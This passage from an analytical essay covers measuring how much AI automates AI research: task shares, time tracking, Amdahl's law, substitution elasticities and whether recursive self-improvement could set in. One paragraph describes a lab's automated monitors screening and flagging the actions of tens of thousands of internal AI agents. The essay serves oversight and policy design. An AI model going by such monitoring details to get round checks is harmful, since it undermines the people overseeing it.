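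Tasks that AI takes over completely can disappear from the data in a different way. Chan and colleagues warn that when companies survey staff about the help they get from AI, researchers may not report gains on a task they no longer consider part of their job. The same could happen to a task list that a lab updates by asking people what they do. If the example lab's researchers stopped mentioning coding, the list would shrink to 50 hours of pre-AI work, of which AI did only the 20 hours of running experiments. The share would fall from 70% to 40% because AI had taken over the coding. A lab can prevent this by keeping old tasks on the list, but that has the same drawback as keeping its old mix of work as the weights, so the drafters of a trigger have to choose which problem to accept.

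New tasks cause the opposite problem. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they had to be monitored. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

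People spent no hours on this supervision before AI, but one could estimate how long it would have taken them. If reading one flagged transcript took ten minutes, the weekly 100,000 would require more than 400 full-time reviewers. Adding those hours to AI's side would raise its share considerably, although Anthropic would probably never have hired 400 people for this. Leaving them out would omit a task that people increasingly depend on to control the research. It seems better to report such work separately than to either count those hours or leave them out.

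Some human tasks may become unnecessary without AI ever doing them. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo summarising key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they had other ways of communicating with one another. Suppose five of the example lab's 15 analysis hours went on such memos. If AI took over everything else and the memos were no longer needed, a list that still included them would show AI doing 95% of the work. A trigger set at full automation would never be met, even after people had stopped contributing. Removing the memos from the list would solve this, but someone would first have to decide that they were unnecessary, probably while staff were still writing them.

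The list could also become completely outdated. Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list based on today's work would then miss what mattered. This is another reason to act on AL4 rather than wait for AL5, since the list is most reliable while AI research still resembles that work.

### Tracking researchers' time

Records of how researchers spend their hours are a second source that doesn't require anyone to judge automation levels. Chan and colleagues propose tracking software with three categories for work with AI and eight for ordinary research: writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, reading papers, designing systems, meeting colleagues and setting up tools.

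Chan and colleagues would regard a shift of time from the ordinary activities to work with AI as strong evidence of automation. The software would also record time spent on at least some of the new tasks that a survey might miss, since it has a separate category for reviewing AI's output. That category would show how much time people still spend checking the AI, which is directly relevant to the worry that they will lose their understanding of the research. The tracking should get easier as AI improves, because AI can do the classifying.

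The mean and median shares of time can be very different when some researchers adopt AI faster than others. Staff at the example lab spend an average of 19% of their time on tasks that AI now does. Everyone might spend about a fifth of the week on these tasks, or 38 out of 100 researchers might spend half their time on them and the other 62 none, making the median zero. The lab's task share would be the same in both cases, but in the second a few teams might be close to full automation while most of the company had barely changed.

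Time records could also help settle whether coding at the example lab was at AL3 or AL4. Researchers who spent their five hours writing a few long requests and checking the finished code would be supervising. If they spent those hours making dozens of short corrections, they would be directing the work closely. The weekly totals would be the same in both cases, so the lab would have to record the order of events, which employees would probably find more intrusive.

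The method has mostly the same limits as any timesheet. Hours spent on code don't measure the code's quality, and an hour of reviewing AI's work may be more tiring than an hour of writing. Chan and colleagues also point out that time is hard to compare across researchers with different skills and problems, and that how researchers spend it can shift for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if a company moved staff from building models to studying their behaviour, its records would change even if automation did not. They consider the data's commercial sensitivity low to moderate, although detailed categories could give rivals clues about a company's priorities.

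Counting hours is least useful for high-level research decisions. Choosing which model to train may take only a few meetings but shape months of work. For these decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time a company launches a training run, divides up its compute or releases a model. Staff would report whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. The answers could be biased, since researchers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI.

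Companies could also publish lists of the actions that AI may take without human approval. Auditors could use such a list almost as a written test of AL5. If a person must approve every new training run, for example, AI can't be autonomous at launching them, whatever its rating. Permission alone wouldn't prove that AI was acting without approval, but the company's decision to grant it would leave a dated record.

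## Turning a task share into a research speed-up

How much AI speeds up a lab's research depends on the share of the work it does, how fast it does that share, how long people spend checking it, and how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. If AI does 70% of the research, reasonable assumptions about the other factors give a labour speed-up of anywhere from about two to about eleven times, meaning that staff get that many times as much research work done as they would without AI. AI progress itself may speed up by less, because experiments also need research compute.

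### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the basic argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Part of any program has to run one step at a time, and extra processors don't shorten that part. In AI research, the work that only people can do limits the speed-up in the same way.

Suppose a piece of research used to take one unit of staff time. AI takes over a fraction f of it and does that fraction k times faster, so this part now takes f/k. The other part, 1 − f, takes as long as it always did. The total is 1 − f + f/k, and in the time that one piece of research used to take, the staff can now do this many:

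labour speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/k)

At the example lab, f is 0.7 and k is 10, so the total is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 and the speed-up is 2.7, far less than ten. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 30 of every 100 hours would limit the lab to 100 ÷ 30, or 3.3 times its old output. Making the AI a hundred times faster than people instead of ten would therefore gain the lab little, while handing over another task would gain it much more.

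The formula leaves out the extra work that AI creates for staff. Suppose the lab's staff spend eight hours reviewing AI's output for every 100 hours of original work. The total rises from 37 hours to 45, and the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 2.2. The task share stays at 70% because it is measured in pre-AI hours, and this review didn't exist before AI. Review time could also grow. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers may make more errors than people and will produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour that need checking, although better models and AI tools for checking could reduce review time.

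Giving AI enough to do also takes time. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, uses Amdahl's law to argue that adding more agents will bring diminishing gains. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to running three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. Even if AI writes the task lists, he expects the models to run into the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. He is judging from experience and gives no measurements.

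The order of the tasks matters as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of required steps, in which a firm can give AI several neighbouring steps as one "chain". The gains then depend on whether the steps that suit AI are next to each other. If the example lab spent two hours checking the work each time it passed from AI back to a person, one chain would need two hours of checking and leave a speed-up of 2.6. Four chains would need eight hours and bring the speed-up back to 2.2, although the task share would be 70% in both cases.

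Chains can also raise AI's share of tasks without any improvement in AI. In the model, a firm may give AI a step that people do better, because returning it to a person would break the chain. Demirer and colleagues report that existing AI use fits this, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side. So the share will probably rise in jumps.

### The last few points of the share

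The table applies Amdahl's law to higher shares, without any time for review.

| Task share (f) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 85% | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, the lab reaches 3.3 times its old output at a share of 70%, 16.8 times at 95%, and 100 times at 100%. Going from 70% to 71% adds about 0.1 to the speed-up, whereas going from 99% to 100% doubles it, from 50 to 100. At 95%, people still work five of the roughly six hours that remain, so removing even one of those five makes a large difference. A lab's share can therefore look nearly complete when its research has sped up only modestly, and then hardly change while the research speeds up much more.

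Chan and colleagues see this weakness in their own metrics, and they give setting the high-level direction of research as an example of a last activity that still depends on people. Suppose the example lab's AI could do everything else, and that choosing directions had taken five of the original 100 hours. AI's share would be 95%. With AI a hundred times faster than people and eight hours of review, the speed-up would be only 7.2, because review would take longer than all the other work combined. If AI then learned to choose directions and the staff also stopped reviewing its work, AI's share would rise by five points, to 100%, while the speed-up would rise 14-fold, to 100.

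A drafter can run the formula backwards to find the share that corresponds to a chosen speed-up. Research goes S times faster at a share of (1 − 1/S) ÷ (1 − 1/k), where k is how many times faster AI is than people. For a doubling, the share is 56% if k is 10 and 51% if k is 100, so a rough guess at k will do. For a tenfold speed-up, the shares are 100% and 91%, so a drafter would need a good estimate of k. The share would also have to be very accurate. With k at 100, an error of three points either way at 70% gives a speed-up between 3.0 and 3.6, but the same error at 95% gives one between 11 and 34. One doubtful rating can shift a share by tens of points, so a threshold in the nineties would be almost useless as a measure of speed.

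### Converting a published share

Amdahl's formula works only if the share is measured in pre-AI hours. If the share g is instead measured in present working time, like the example lab's 19%, the speed-up is 1 − g + gk, because work on AI's tasks that takes an hour now used to take k hours. For the lab this is 0.81 + 1.9, which again comes to 2.7. Putting the 19% into Amdahl's formula would wrongly give 1.2.

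A reader could easily misjudge the research speed-up implied by a company's figures, because it depends on whether tasks are weighted by staff hours from before AI or from today. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) that Anthropic built its index by sorting its model R&D into 378 categories and weighting each by the staff time spent on it. AI leads 26% of the work. If it did that work ten times faster than people, this alone would speed research up by a factor of 1.3 if the weights were pre-AI hours, or 3.3 if they were the hours that staff spend today.

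Neither number is an estimate of Anthropic's real speed-up, because the tenfold figure is invented and AI also helps with most of the other work. The calculation can include that help by dividing each part of the work by its own speed and adding the results. Suppose the weights are pre-AI hours, the 26% of work that AI leads goes ten times faster, the 64% on which it collaborates goes twice as fast, and the remaining 10% goes no faster. The time needed falls to 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.1, or about 0.45 of what it was, which is a speed-up of 2.2. If collaboration made the 64% only 20% faster, the speed-up would be 1.5. The answer depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the work it doesn't lead, which the automation levels don't measure.

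### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same proportions of coding, experiments, analysis and choosing what to try. Real labs can vary these proportions somewhat. If experiments become easy to run, a lab can try twenty versions of an idea instead of having a senior researcher think hard about which one to try. The extra experiments replace some of the thinking, though probably not all of it.

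Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the kinds of work must be combined in fixed proportions, so extra work of one kind is useless without more of the others. Between 0 and 1, extra work of one kind helps, but the scarcest kind still limits total output. Above 1, enough of one kind could replace another completely, and human work would no longer limit total output.

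Tadepalli works out the limit for values of σ from 0 up to 1. His model weights research tasks by the hours they take people, as the task share does. AI workers can do a fraction f of the tasks without help, and the human researchers concentrate on the others. His share counts what AI could do, which may be more than a company has handed over. With unlimited AI labour, research output could rise no higher than:

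human labour × (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

At f = 70% and σ = 0, the exponent is −1 and the ceiling is 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 times what the staff could do alone, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives for instant AI. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is −2 and the ceiling is 1 ÷ 0.09, or 11.1, which is the product of two gains of 3.3. The first comes from the staff putting all their time into the 30% of tasks that only they can do. The second comes from the huge surplus of AI work, which partly makes up for the scarce human work.

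One can check the ceiling by starting with a limited amount of AI labour and letting it grow. Let x be the number of AI workers per human researcher, where one AI worker gets through as much of AI's tasks as one person would. At σ = 0.5, Tadepalli's equation for research output simplifies to:

labour speed-up = 1/(f²/x + (1 − f)²)

As x grows, the first term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − f)². The simplified equation holds only until AI labour is spread so thinly over its tasks that people would get more done by helping with them. Beyond that point the speed-up is 1 + x, the total labour of people and AI workers per person.

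The table shows how much this matters for a lab with ten AI workers per researcher.

| Share AI can do | σ = 0, ten AI workers per researcher | σ = 0.5, ten AI workers per researcher | σ = 0.5, unlimited AI workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 7.2 | 11.1 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 10.6 | 44 |
| 95% | 11 | 11 | 400 |

The last few points of the share matter less in the middle columns. The speed-up in both reaches at most 11, because one researcher and ten AI workers can't do the work of more than eleven people in this model. If σ is 0, a lab at 85% still has a good deal of its speed-up to come. If σ is 0.5, it already has nearly all of it, so a trigger set at 85% would take effect after the acceleration it was supposed to prevent. In the last column, where AI labour is unlimited, the final points again matter more than all the others together.

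Knowing σ would therefore help a great deal, but Tadepalli writes that no estimate of it exists. The nearest evidence concerns a different pair of inputs, research compute and staff. He uses 0.61, the value in the GATE model, and tries a range from 0 to 0.83. At a 70% share, the ceiling on the speed-up is 3.3 at the bottom of that range, about 22 at 0.61 and nearly 1,200 at the top. The lab would run out of AI workers long before reaching the last figure, so it isn't a forecast. But because the ceiling could be that high, nobody can know how large a speed-up a 70% threshold allows without also knowing how much AI labour the lab has.

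### When people do the remaining work better

So far the example lab has spent the time it saves on more projects, but it could instead do the same number of projects and take more care over each one. AI saves 63 of every 100 hours. If staff spent all the saved hours on analysis, choosing directions and review, each project would get 93 hours of this work instead of 30.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds a model of jobs around this second option. It draws on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 argument that one badly done step can ruin the value of all the others, as a failed O-ring, a rubber seal, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such a job, output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

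The economics blogger aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the model for a job made up of equal tasks, where the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. If AI takes over two of four tasks and does them as well as the worker did, the worker has twice as long for each of the other two. Each of those then comes out twice as good, and the whole job is worth 2 × 2 = 4 times as much. If the AI were only half as good as the worker at its two tasks, the job would be worth the same as before, because the two halvings would cancel the two doublings.

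If AI takes over a third task, the worker has four times as long for the last one and does it four times better than before AI, so the job is again worth four times as much as it was at the start. If the firm then gave the last task to an AI that only matched the worker's original quality, the job's value would fall back to its starting level. Judged on quality alone, the AI would have to be four times as good as the original worker to be worth using, and this standard rises as AI's share of the tasks grows. A very cheap AI might still be worth using because it could do far more jobs.

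Partial automation therefore makes people more valuable. Amodei similarly suggested in May 2026 that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who can spend time on strategy instead of reviewing routine documents, though he adds that the same change could leave less work and fewer lawyers. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up automation task by task will overstate how many workers it displaces. Reading a 70% task share as meaning that a lab needs 70% fewer researchers would overstate displacement in the same way.

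The model gives a second reason to expect jumps. Automating one task changes how much the firm would gain from automating another, so the firm may automate nothing for a while and then several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly throughout. A lab could therefore go from well under a limit to well over it within a month.

It's less clear how well the O-ring assumption fits AI research. It seems reasonable for a large training run, where a single unnoticed fault can waste months of work. It fits exploratory experiments much less well, since one bad experiment out of 50 doesn't spoil the other 49. Quality probably doesn't keep rising in proportion to time either. A researcher who has thought about a decision for a week may gain little from thinking about it for a month. If so, the lab would do better to spend its extra hours on more projects, and the estimate of 2.7 would be closer to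 the truth.

However a lab uses the time, the effect on demand for its staff reverses as automation becomes complete. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict. Growiec, in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers it. In his model, machines go from complementing people to replacing them as σ rises from below 1 to above 1. The example lab might compete harder for researchers and pay them more every year while its share rose from 70% to 95%. An outsider could easily take this as evidence that AI was nowhere near replacing them, but in Growiec's model the same pattern occurs in the last years before full automation.

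## Judging whether the speed-up feeds on itself

The example lab's labour speed-up of 2.7 could be a one-time gain. If its AI stopped improving, staff would still do 2.7 times as much research as before, but each improvement to the lab's models would take more work than the last, and progress would gradually slow again. Self-acceleration happens only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next one. A large speed-up doesn't prove that this has begun, so a drafter needs to know which of AI's shares, if any, would reveal it.

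### How fast improvements get harder

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an invented case in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AI researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

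If the next doubling took only three papers, it would need a month and a half, and later doublings would be even faster. By this arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but nobody knows how much earlier.

Eth and Davidson describe the difference with one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the relevant research done so far) doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as much work as the last, r is 1. In the invented case, r is about 0.6 when the work triples with each doubling and about 1.7 when it grows by half.

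Researchers estimate r from past progress by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency grew 28% a year and the workforce grew roughly 7%, which gives an r of about 4. The other central estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
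| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Even Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Their own best guess for AI software was higher, at 1 to 4, because Epoch AI's estimates leave out gains from better prompting and tools and from abilities that older systems lacked. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario in which research compute stops growing. Tadepalli lists several later estimates, including 1.9 for language models and 1.2 from Davidson and Thomas Houlden (with a range of 0.4 to 3.6). The calculations below use 1.2.

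### The condition for self-acceleration

When software efficiency rises by 1%, the next 1% takes about 1/r per cent more research effort, or 0.83% if r is 1.2. Progress speeds up only if the better AI adds more effort than that. Let e be the percentage by which research effort rises when AI improves by 1%. Self-acceleration then requires:

r × e > 1

The strength of the loop is the product r × e. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is 1% more efficient can run 1% more AI researchers, so e is 1 and the strength of the loop equals r. If AI does none of the research, e is 0 and the speed-up can't feed on itself, however high r is. Labs today are somewhere in between, so for them e matters at least as much as r.

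A feedback loop with r below 1 can still be dangerous. Eth and Davidson consider a lab that has just automated all its research, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### The loop at the example lab

If the example lab's AI becomes 1% faster and does the same tasks as before, only the time spent on those tasks shrinks. They take seven of the lab's 37 hours, so the lab saves 0.07 hours and its labour speed-up rises by 0.19%. That increase is 1% of AI's 19% share of present working time.

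Research effort also includes compute. If labour and compute count equally, a 0.19% rise in labour raises total effort by only about 0.1%. With r at 1.2, the strength of the loop is 0.23 if only labour matters and 0.11 if compute counts for half. The lab's research would accelerate by itself only if r were about five in the first case and over ten in the second. Both values are far above the estimates for AI software.

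AI can also improve by learning new tasks. If it took over one more hour of the original 100 and did it in a tenth of the time, the lab would save 0.9 of its 37 hours, or 2.4%, and the speed-up would rise by about as much. The AI would have to become about 15% faster at everything it already does to gain the same amount from speed alone. A lab whose calculated feedback loop is weak could therefore still begin to accelerate.

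How much this adds depends on how many new tasks each improvement in software brings. Tadepalli combined the growth in METR's time horizon with the lengths of the 96 test tasks METR uses to measure it, and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. He counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, because some of it comes from larger training runs rather than better software. On his central figures, the work that only people can do shrinks by about 1.3% for each 1% gain in software efficiency. The example lab has 30 points of such work left, so it would gain nearly 0.4 points of task share from a 1% gain.

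| What a 1% software improvement does | Loop strength if only labour matters | Loop strength if labour and compute count equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes AI 1% faster at its present tasks | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Makes AI 1% faster and adds 0.4 points of task share | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The lower row assumes that staff hand over each new task immediately and that AI does it ten times faster from the first day. If AI only matched the staff at first, as Jones and Tonetti assume, handing over a new task would not speed up research until the AI improved further. Tadepalli's test tasks may also poorly represent a lab's real work, which includes decisions that nobody can time. Still, the table suggests that the loop depends more on how quickly the task share rises than on its level. At a 70% share, a lab would be well below the threshold if the share had stopped rising, but might be above it if the share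 were climbing quickly.

### Why spending shares can reveal the loop

The 0.19% figure is a case of a more general result. When a lab minimises its costs, adding 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Suppose the example lab had divided its $300 million budget so that an extra dollar would bring the same amount of research wherever it was spent. Raising every input by 1% would cost $3 million and bring 1% more research effort. Raising AI workers alone by 1% would cost $0.2 million, a fifteenth as much, so it would bring a fifteenth of 1%. AI workers' share of the budget is also a fifteenth, or 6.7%.

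*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to estimate the loop's strength from company accounts. The result assumes that doubling every input doubles research effort, which is harmless because any shortfall can be included in r. The relevant share is that of AI workers alone. The example lab's capital share of 83% would greatly overstate the loop's strength, because most of it pays for research compute, which doesn't become more plentiful when the lab has better AI workers. The 70% task share would also overstate it.

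The result fails if the lab hasn't found the cheapest mix of AI and human labour, and the example lab hasn't. AI workers account for 29% of its labour bill, but making AI 1% faster adds only 0.19% to its labour speed-up. If doubling the spending on AI would double its speed, an extra $1 million for AI would raise output by about 0.9%, while the same money spent on two more researchers would raise it by about 1.6%. The lab would do better to cut its spending on AI to about $15 million. AI would then account for 23% of both the labour bill and working time, and the accounts would measure the loop correctly.

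Real labs are probably further from the cheapest mix, because the best mix keeps changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. No company could plan its hiring and chip purchases around a change that fast. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares remain informative even then, because they reflect what the company believes each input is worth. But a company would look closer to self-acceleration than it was if it bought AI capacity ahead of its next model, and further away if it was slow to adopt its own AI. The second error is more dangerous for a trigger.

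The result counts only the number of AI workers, but new models are usually better as well as cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest correcting for this with older estimates of how well better models can substitute for more copies, which makes a 1% gain in software efficiency worth about 1% to 2% more AI workers. If r is 1, their central value, self-acceleration would then begin once AI workers took up somewhere between half and all of R&D spending, compared with 7% at the example lab.

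That wide range makes it hard to set a legal limit, but the share seems worth collecting. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any lab spends on running AI for its own research. AI's share of present working time is another way to estimate the same thing, without anyone having to put a price on the AI. This share tends to fall as AI gets faster, which is a defect in a measure of automation but correct here, because a lab that is waiting for its people would gain little from even faster AI. Neither share shows how quickly AI is taking on new tasks, so a trigger aimed at self-acceleration would also need to track growth in AI's share of tasks.

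### Estimates for real labs

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the loop for the industry from public data. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They took both software efficiency and research inputs to be growing about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would therefore have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by a little over 15%.

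Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about half. Effort would have to double for AI development to accelerate by itself, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it was not yet doing so.

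The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from staff judging their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean at most about 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort. Both considerations support their conclusion. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models almost certainly add more per point than earlier ones.

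The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The threefold rate comes from a study of pre-training, the first stage of building a model, that used data up to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all stages combined. If software improved tenfold and research inputs still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to roughly 7% a point. That is below their estimate of 9%, so by the same calculation self-acceleration would already have begun. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

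Tadepalli uses a different model and also leaves the question open. His model has two requirements, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. AI has to take on new tasks quickly enough, or the work that only people can do will hold everything up. The cost of running AI also has to fall quickly enough. Otherwise, a lab that automated more tasks would spread the same number of AI workers over more work, and its total workforce would stop growing.

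He measures each requirement as a return on research, like r, that has to exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for taking on new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because the ranges reflect the published evidence, which is poor. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

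This matters for a trigger based on AI's share, because a task share tracks only the requirement that AI progress seems more likely to have met already. The trigger would miss a jump in efficiency, which could start the acceleration. Estimates of efficiency progress also vary widely. One study of open models found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which counted only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies about 9% a year. According to Tadepalli, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software can accelerate itself, more than learning everything else in his model would.

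This seems to conflict with the example lab, where AI taking on one more task helps far more than AI becoming a little faster, but the two apply at different times. The lab's AI is already fast, and most of the remaining time goes to work that only people can do, so reducing that work helps most. As AI takes over the last of it, the number of AI workers becomes the limit and efficiency matters more. A drafter worried about the next year or two would watch for new tasks that AI can do, while one worried about how long an acceleration could last would watch the cost of running AI.

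### Whether research compute stops the loop

Tadepalli's model leaves out research compute, which may be the strongest obstacle to a self-reinforcing speed-up. If the example lab's labour and compute count equally and can partly replace each other, its 2.7-fold gain in labour raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.6. But if experiments are the bottleneck and nothing can replace them, the extra labour adds nothing until the lab buys more chips. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute, and a value near zero would stop a feedback loop that relied only on more labour.

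Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025. They looked at how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute at various times from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the labs bought far more of it per researcher. A simple analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can readily replace each other.

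However, the largest models had grown as well, and testing an idea for a large model may take an experiment of nearly the same size. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is about zero, the loop would stall without more chips.

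They lean towards the second analysis but don't put much weight on it, because they had data on only four companies and had to guess many of the wages. They also had to assume that the ratio of research to training compute was the same for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's ratio in 2024. If the ratio changed much, the result that favours a bottleneck could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the chips or both.

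The main reply is that better ideas save experiments. Forethought lists several ways in which this could happen:

- More efficient software makes the experiments themselves cheaper. If a model the size of GPT-3 could train on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments that once needed a data centre.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.
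- A large AI workforce could find the bugs in an experiment before it ran, choose the most promising ideas, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear.
- Researchers could turn to methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

Estimates of r from past data already include some of these savings, so a lab can't count them again as a reason to expect a stronger loop. AI might add new savings, because millions of AI workers could choose and design experiments with far more care than a few thousand people ever did, but nobody has tested this at scale. The argument fails if experiments have to be as large as the biggest model, because a lab that uses its efficiency gains to train bigger models will then need bigger experiments too. A lab could avoid this by keeping its largest model the same size for a while, though its competitors might not do the same.

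Historical data may also overstate how fast progress would be at fixed compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that bring larger gains at larger scale produced about 2,700-fold of it, which leaves only about 2.6-fold that doesn't depend on scale. If those scale-dependent ideas needed growing compute to be worth finding, progress at fixed compute could be much slower than r implies. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With no new chips, they would have looked for other ideas, and nobody knows how many there are. Eth and Davidson try to allow for this with a lower range for r, 0.5 to 2, which has 1 well inside it.

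A lab's feedback loop could be weak while the lab waits for a new data centre and much stronger once it opens, even if AI's share of tasks stays the same, so a trigger based only on that share could miss the change.

### How long it lasts and how far it spreads

Self-acceleration can begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of model building very quickly until the rest becomes the bottleneck. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. They consider spurts likely because AI does better where results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, than where they are slow to check, such as redesigning the model's architecture. AI might also get better at improving its own algorithms without improving as fast at most other work.

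Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also accounts for how long each round of improvement takes. His "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, has a threshold of 1, above which self-acceleration begins. It compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity, after losses in testing and adoption, with how quickly research gets harder. However fast the research, a gain can multiply by at most this number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

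Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle, which in Burtsev's model slows the amplification without stopping it. If the cycle took eight months instead of six, a gain could grow at most about 1.8-fold in a year, down from 2.25-fold, but the reproduction number would stay at 1.5.

Burtsev also shows that the speed of progress is poor evidence of whether the speed-up feeds on itself. More staff and more chips can produce fast progress with a reproduction number below 1, while progress at a lab that has just passed 1 may look no different from before. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether the number there is above or below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations the number never reaches 1, but AI feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. He chose the simulation's values to illustrate the mechanism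 rather than estimating them from data, so the years mean little. But the simulation suggests that a trigger set exactly at the start of self-acceleration would allow a good deal of acceleration first.

The loop can also run between companies. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, through published work, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Their combined number is 1.1, so the pair is accelerating although neither lab would be on its own. An inspector who counted only each lab's gains from its own improvements would miss the acceleration. This is a reason to collect the figures from all the leading developers at once.

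The widest loop runs through the economy, as better AI earns money that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with the technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps others. In its simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. The economic loop can thus partly make up for a weak software loop, and a lab that calculated its loop strength with compute held fixed would miss this effect.

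Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration partly because they expect it to be slower. Chips and power stations take years to build, and money can't always buy them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

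## Checking the share against past automation: compilers and chip design tools

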